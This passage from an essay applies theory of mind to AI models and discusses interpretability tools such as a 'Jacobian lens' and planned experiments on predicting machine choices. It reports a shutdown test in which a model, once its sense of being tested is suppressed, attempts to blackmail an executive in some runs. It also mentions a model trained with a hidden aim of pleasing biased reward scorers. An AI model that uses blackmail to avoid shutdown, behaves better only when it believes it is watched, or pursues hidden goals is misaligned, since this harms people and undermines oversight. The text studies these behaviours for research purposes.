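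Existing methods for reading attitudes from a model give mixed results. In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers found the part of a language model that mattered most for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and altered it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model then also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Someone who attributed to the model a human's belief that the tower is in Rome would have predicted the advice correctly but the completion wrongly.

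### Reading words from a model's internal activity

Gurnee and colleagues developed a more open-ended method, called the Jacobian lens, which does not require researchers to decide in advance which facts to look for. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers measured how a small change in *h* affects the model's final state, both at that point in the text and later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. The average is a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. They then calculate

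scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here *norm* rescales the numbers, and W is the table the model itself uses to turn its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula that the human model uses for choices. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the current state makes the model more likely to produce at some point in an average context.

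When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the list before the model named it. After they replaced the direction for "soccer" in its internal activity with the one for "rugby", the model reported thinking of rugby. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" and then "seven" appeared at successive layers, although neither number was in the text it was writing.

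Readers can easily misread the lists. In one test, the same model read emails showing that an executive who was about to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lists included "leverage", "threatening" and "solution". Many readers would have predicted blackmail from these words, but the model never attempted it in 180 runs across six versions of the test. The words could belong to a plan, to a plan the model had considered and rejected, or to a description of the trap someone had set for it. Readers can't tell which from the lists, because they contain concepts but not the model's attitudes toward them.

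"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or about 7%. This result can be described in terms of belief. The model behaved as if it had stopped believing that the situation was a test, and the human theory predicts that some agents will behave worse when they no longer think they are being tested. Anyone who expected blackmail in most runs would still have been wrong, since the model usually refused on ethical grounds.

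Other results are harder to express as beliefs or goals. In one trial, the model had to continue a passage that called for an adjective, and it produced "unacceptable". The word "adjective" did not appear in the lists, although it did when the researchers asked which part of speech came next. The model had used the grammar without having it available in words, much as English speakers do. The lens describes a part of the model's internal activity that accounts for at most 10% of the variation at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a list such as "spider", "legs", "eight" leaves out how the concepts fit together, and that some lists make no sense to a human reader.

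The lens can still reveal something that the other two theories could miss. For the model trained to please biased scorers, it listed "reward" and "bias" even on questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but it listed neither word for a similar model without that training. An observer might therefore have suspected a hidden aim before seeing any odd recipes. But the researchers already knew about the aim and checked for those two words. Somebody auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice them among many others, and could not predict from "reward" that the recipes would contain chocolate.

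Using the lens requires access to the model's parameters, and researchers have to calculate a new set of tables for each model. After that, reading a state takes only one multiplication per layer. Interpreting the words takes more effort, and the reader has to supply the missing attitudes, probably from her theory of human mind.

A theory with no mental states is possible for simpler machines. Mahdavian and Diehl Martinez (2018), in *Theory of Machine Networks*, adapted ToMnet to predict how cars in a racing simulator would move in response to throttle, brakes and steering. They trained it on 42 cars and tested it on 12 others, and its errors were very small on both. It represented each car as a list of numbers, with no beliefs or goals. However, the network saw the car's recent movements, recorded ten times a second, and a car's motion mostly stays the same over a tenth of a second. The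 paper reports no comparison with a simple rule that predicts unchanged motion, so it is hard to tell how much the network had learned about engines. A car's input is also much simpler than a language model's, because a car has three controls and a language model may receive any text.

### A stepwise experiment

An experiment could measure how much each departure from the human theory improves prediction. Researchers would give people and machines the same varied set of tasks, such as finding hidden objects, bargaining and choosing between bets. They would then proceed as follows:

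1. Fit a model with beliefs, desires and β to the human choices, and measure its error on people and tasks it has not seen.
2. Apply the fitted model to the machines without changing anything.
3. Refit its values to the machines' choices on some tasks, and measure the error on the others.
4. Add variables one at a time, such as wording or the text in view, and again measure the error on tasks left out of the fitting.

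The parcel examples illustrate possible results. The table gives the average error in nats for the robot that senses through screens and the agent that responds to wording, starting from the human assumption that the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the parcel being in box A.

| Step | Robot that senses through screens | Agent that responds to wording |
|---|---|---|
| Human model unchanged | 3.95 | 2.02 |
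| Values refitted | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Wording added | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The unchanged model does much worse on the robot, although the robot differs from people only in degree. Refitting removes all the avoidable error for the robot and about 70% of it for the agent that responds to wording. A difference in kind shows up as error that remains after refitting and that a new variable then removes, which is 0.60 nats for this agent and zero for the robot. The 70% figure alone could suggest that the agent's difference is mostly one of degree.

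The remaining 0.09 nats comes from the agents' own randomness. Researchers can estimate this amount for a language model by giving it the same prompt many times in fresh sessions. They can't do quite the same with people, who remember the question.

Researchers should also add each new variable to the model of human choices. If wording, for example, improves predictions about people too, they should compare machines with the improved human model.

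Parts of this experiment have been done. In the small study by Vafa and colleagues, people applied one unadjusted theory to answers from humans and language models, and it fitted the humans better. Goldstein and Levinstein describe another case that began with a psychological model of how people decide whether to call something a mop. In this model, the object's structure and what someone does with it matter more than why its maker created it or what the user is trying to achieve. Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-4 stories that varied these factors, and its judgements followed the same pattern as people's. This suggests that the human model can sometimes transfer without new variables, but the task only involved applying a word, and the study did not go through the later steps.

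The most ambitious attempt at the first step is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost all of the experiments, Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models psychologists designed for those tasks.

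Critics doubt that Centaur makes its choices the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven. Others removed or changed the instructions for some tasks and found that Centaur still often predicted people's choices, which suggests it relied partly on patterns in the answers.

Centaur would be a poor choice for the later steps even if these critics were wrong. It has no separate settings for beliefs, desires and reliability, so researchers who retrained it on machines' choices could not tell whether they had changed a value or added a variable. It might also predict other language models well because it is built from one itself. It could be more useful for checking the first step. If Centaur predicts people much better than the model with beliefs, desires and β does, that model probably lacks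 variables that matter for people, and researchers should look for those before testing machines.
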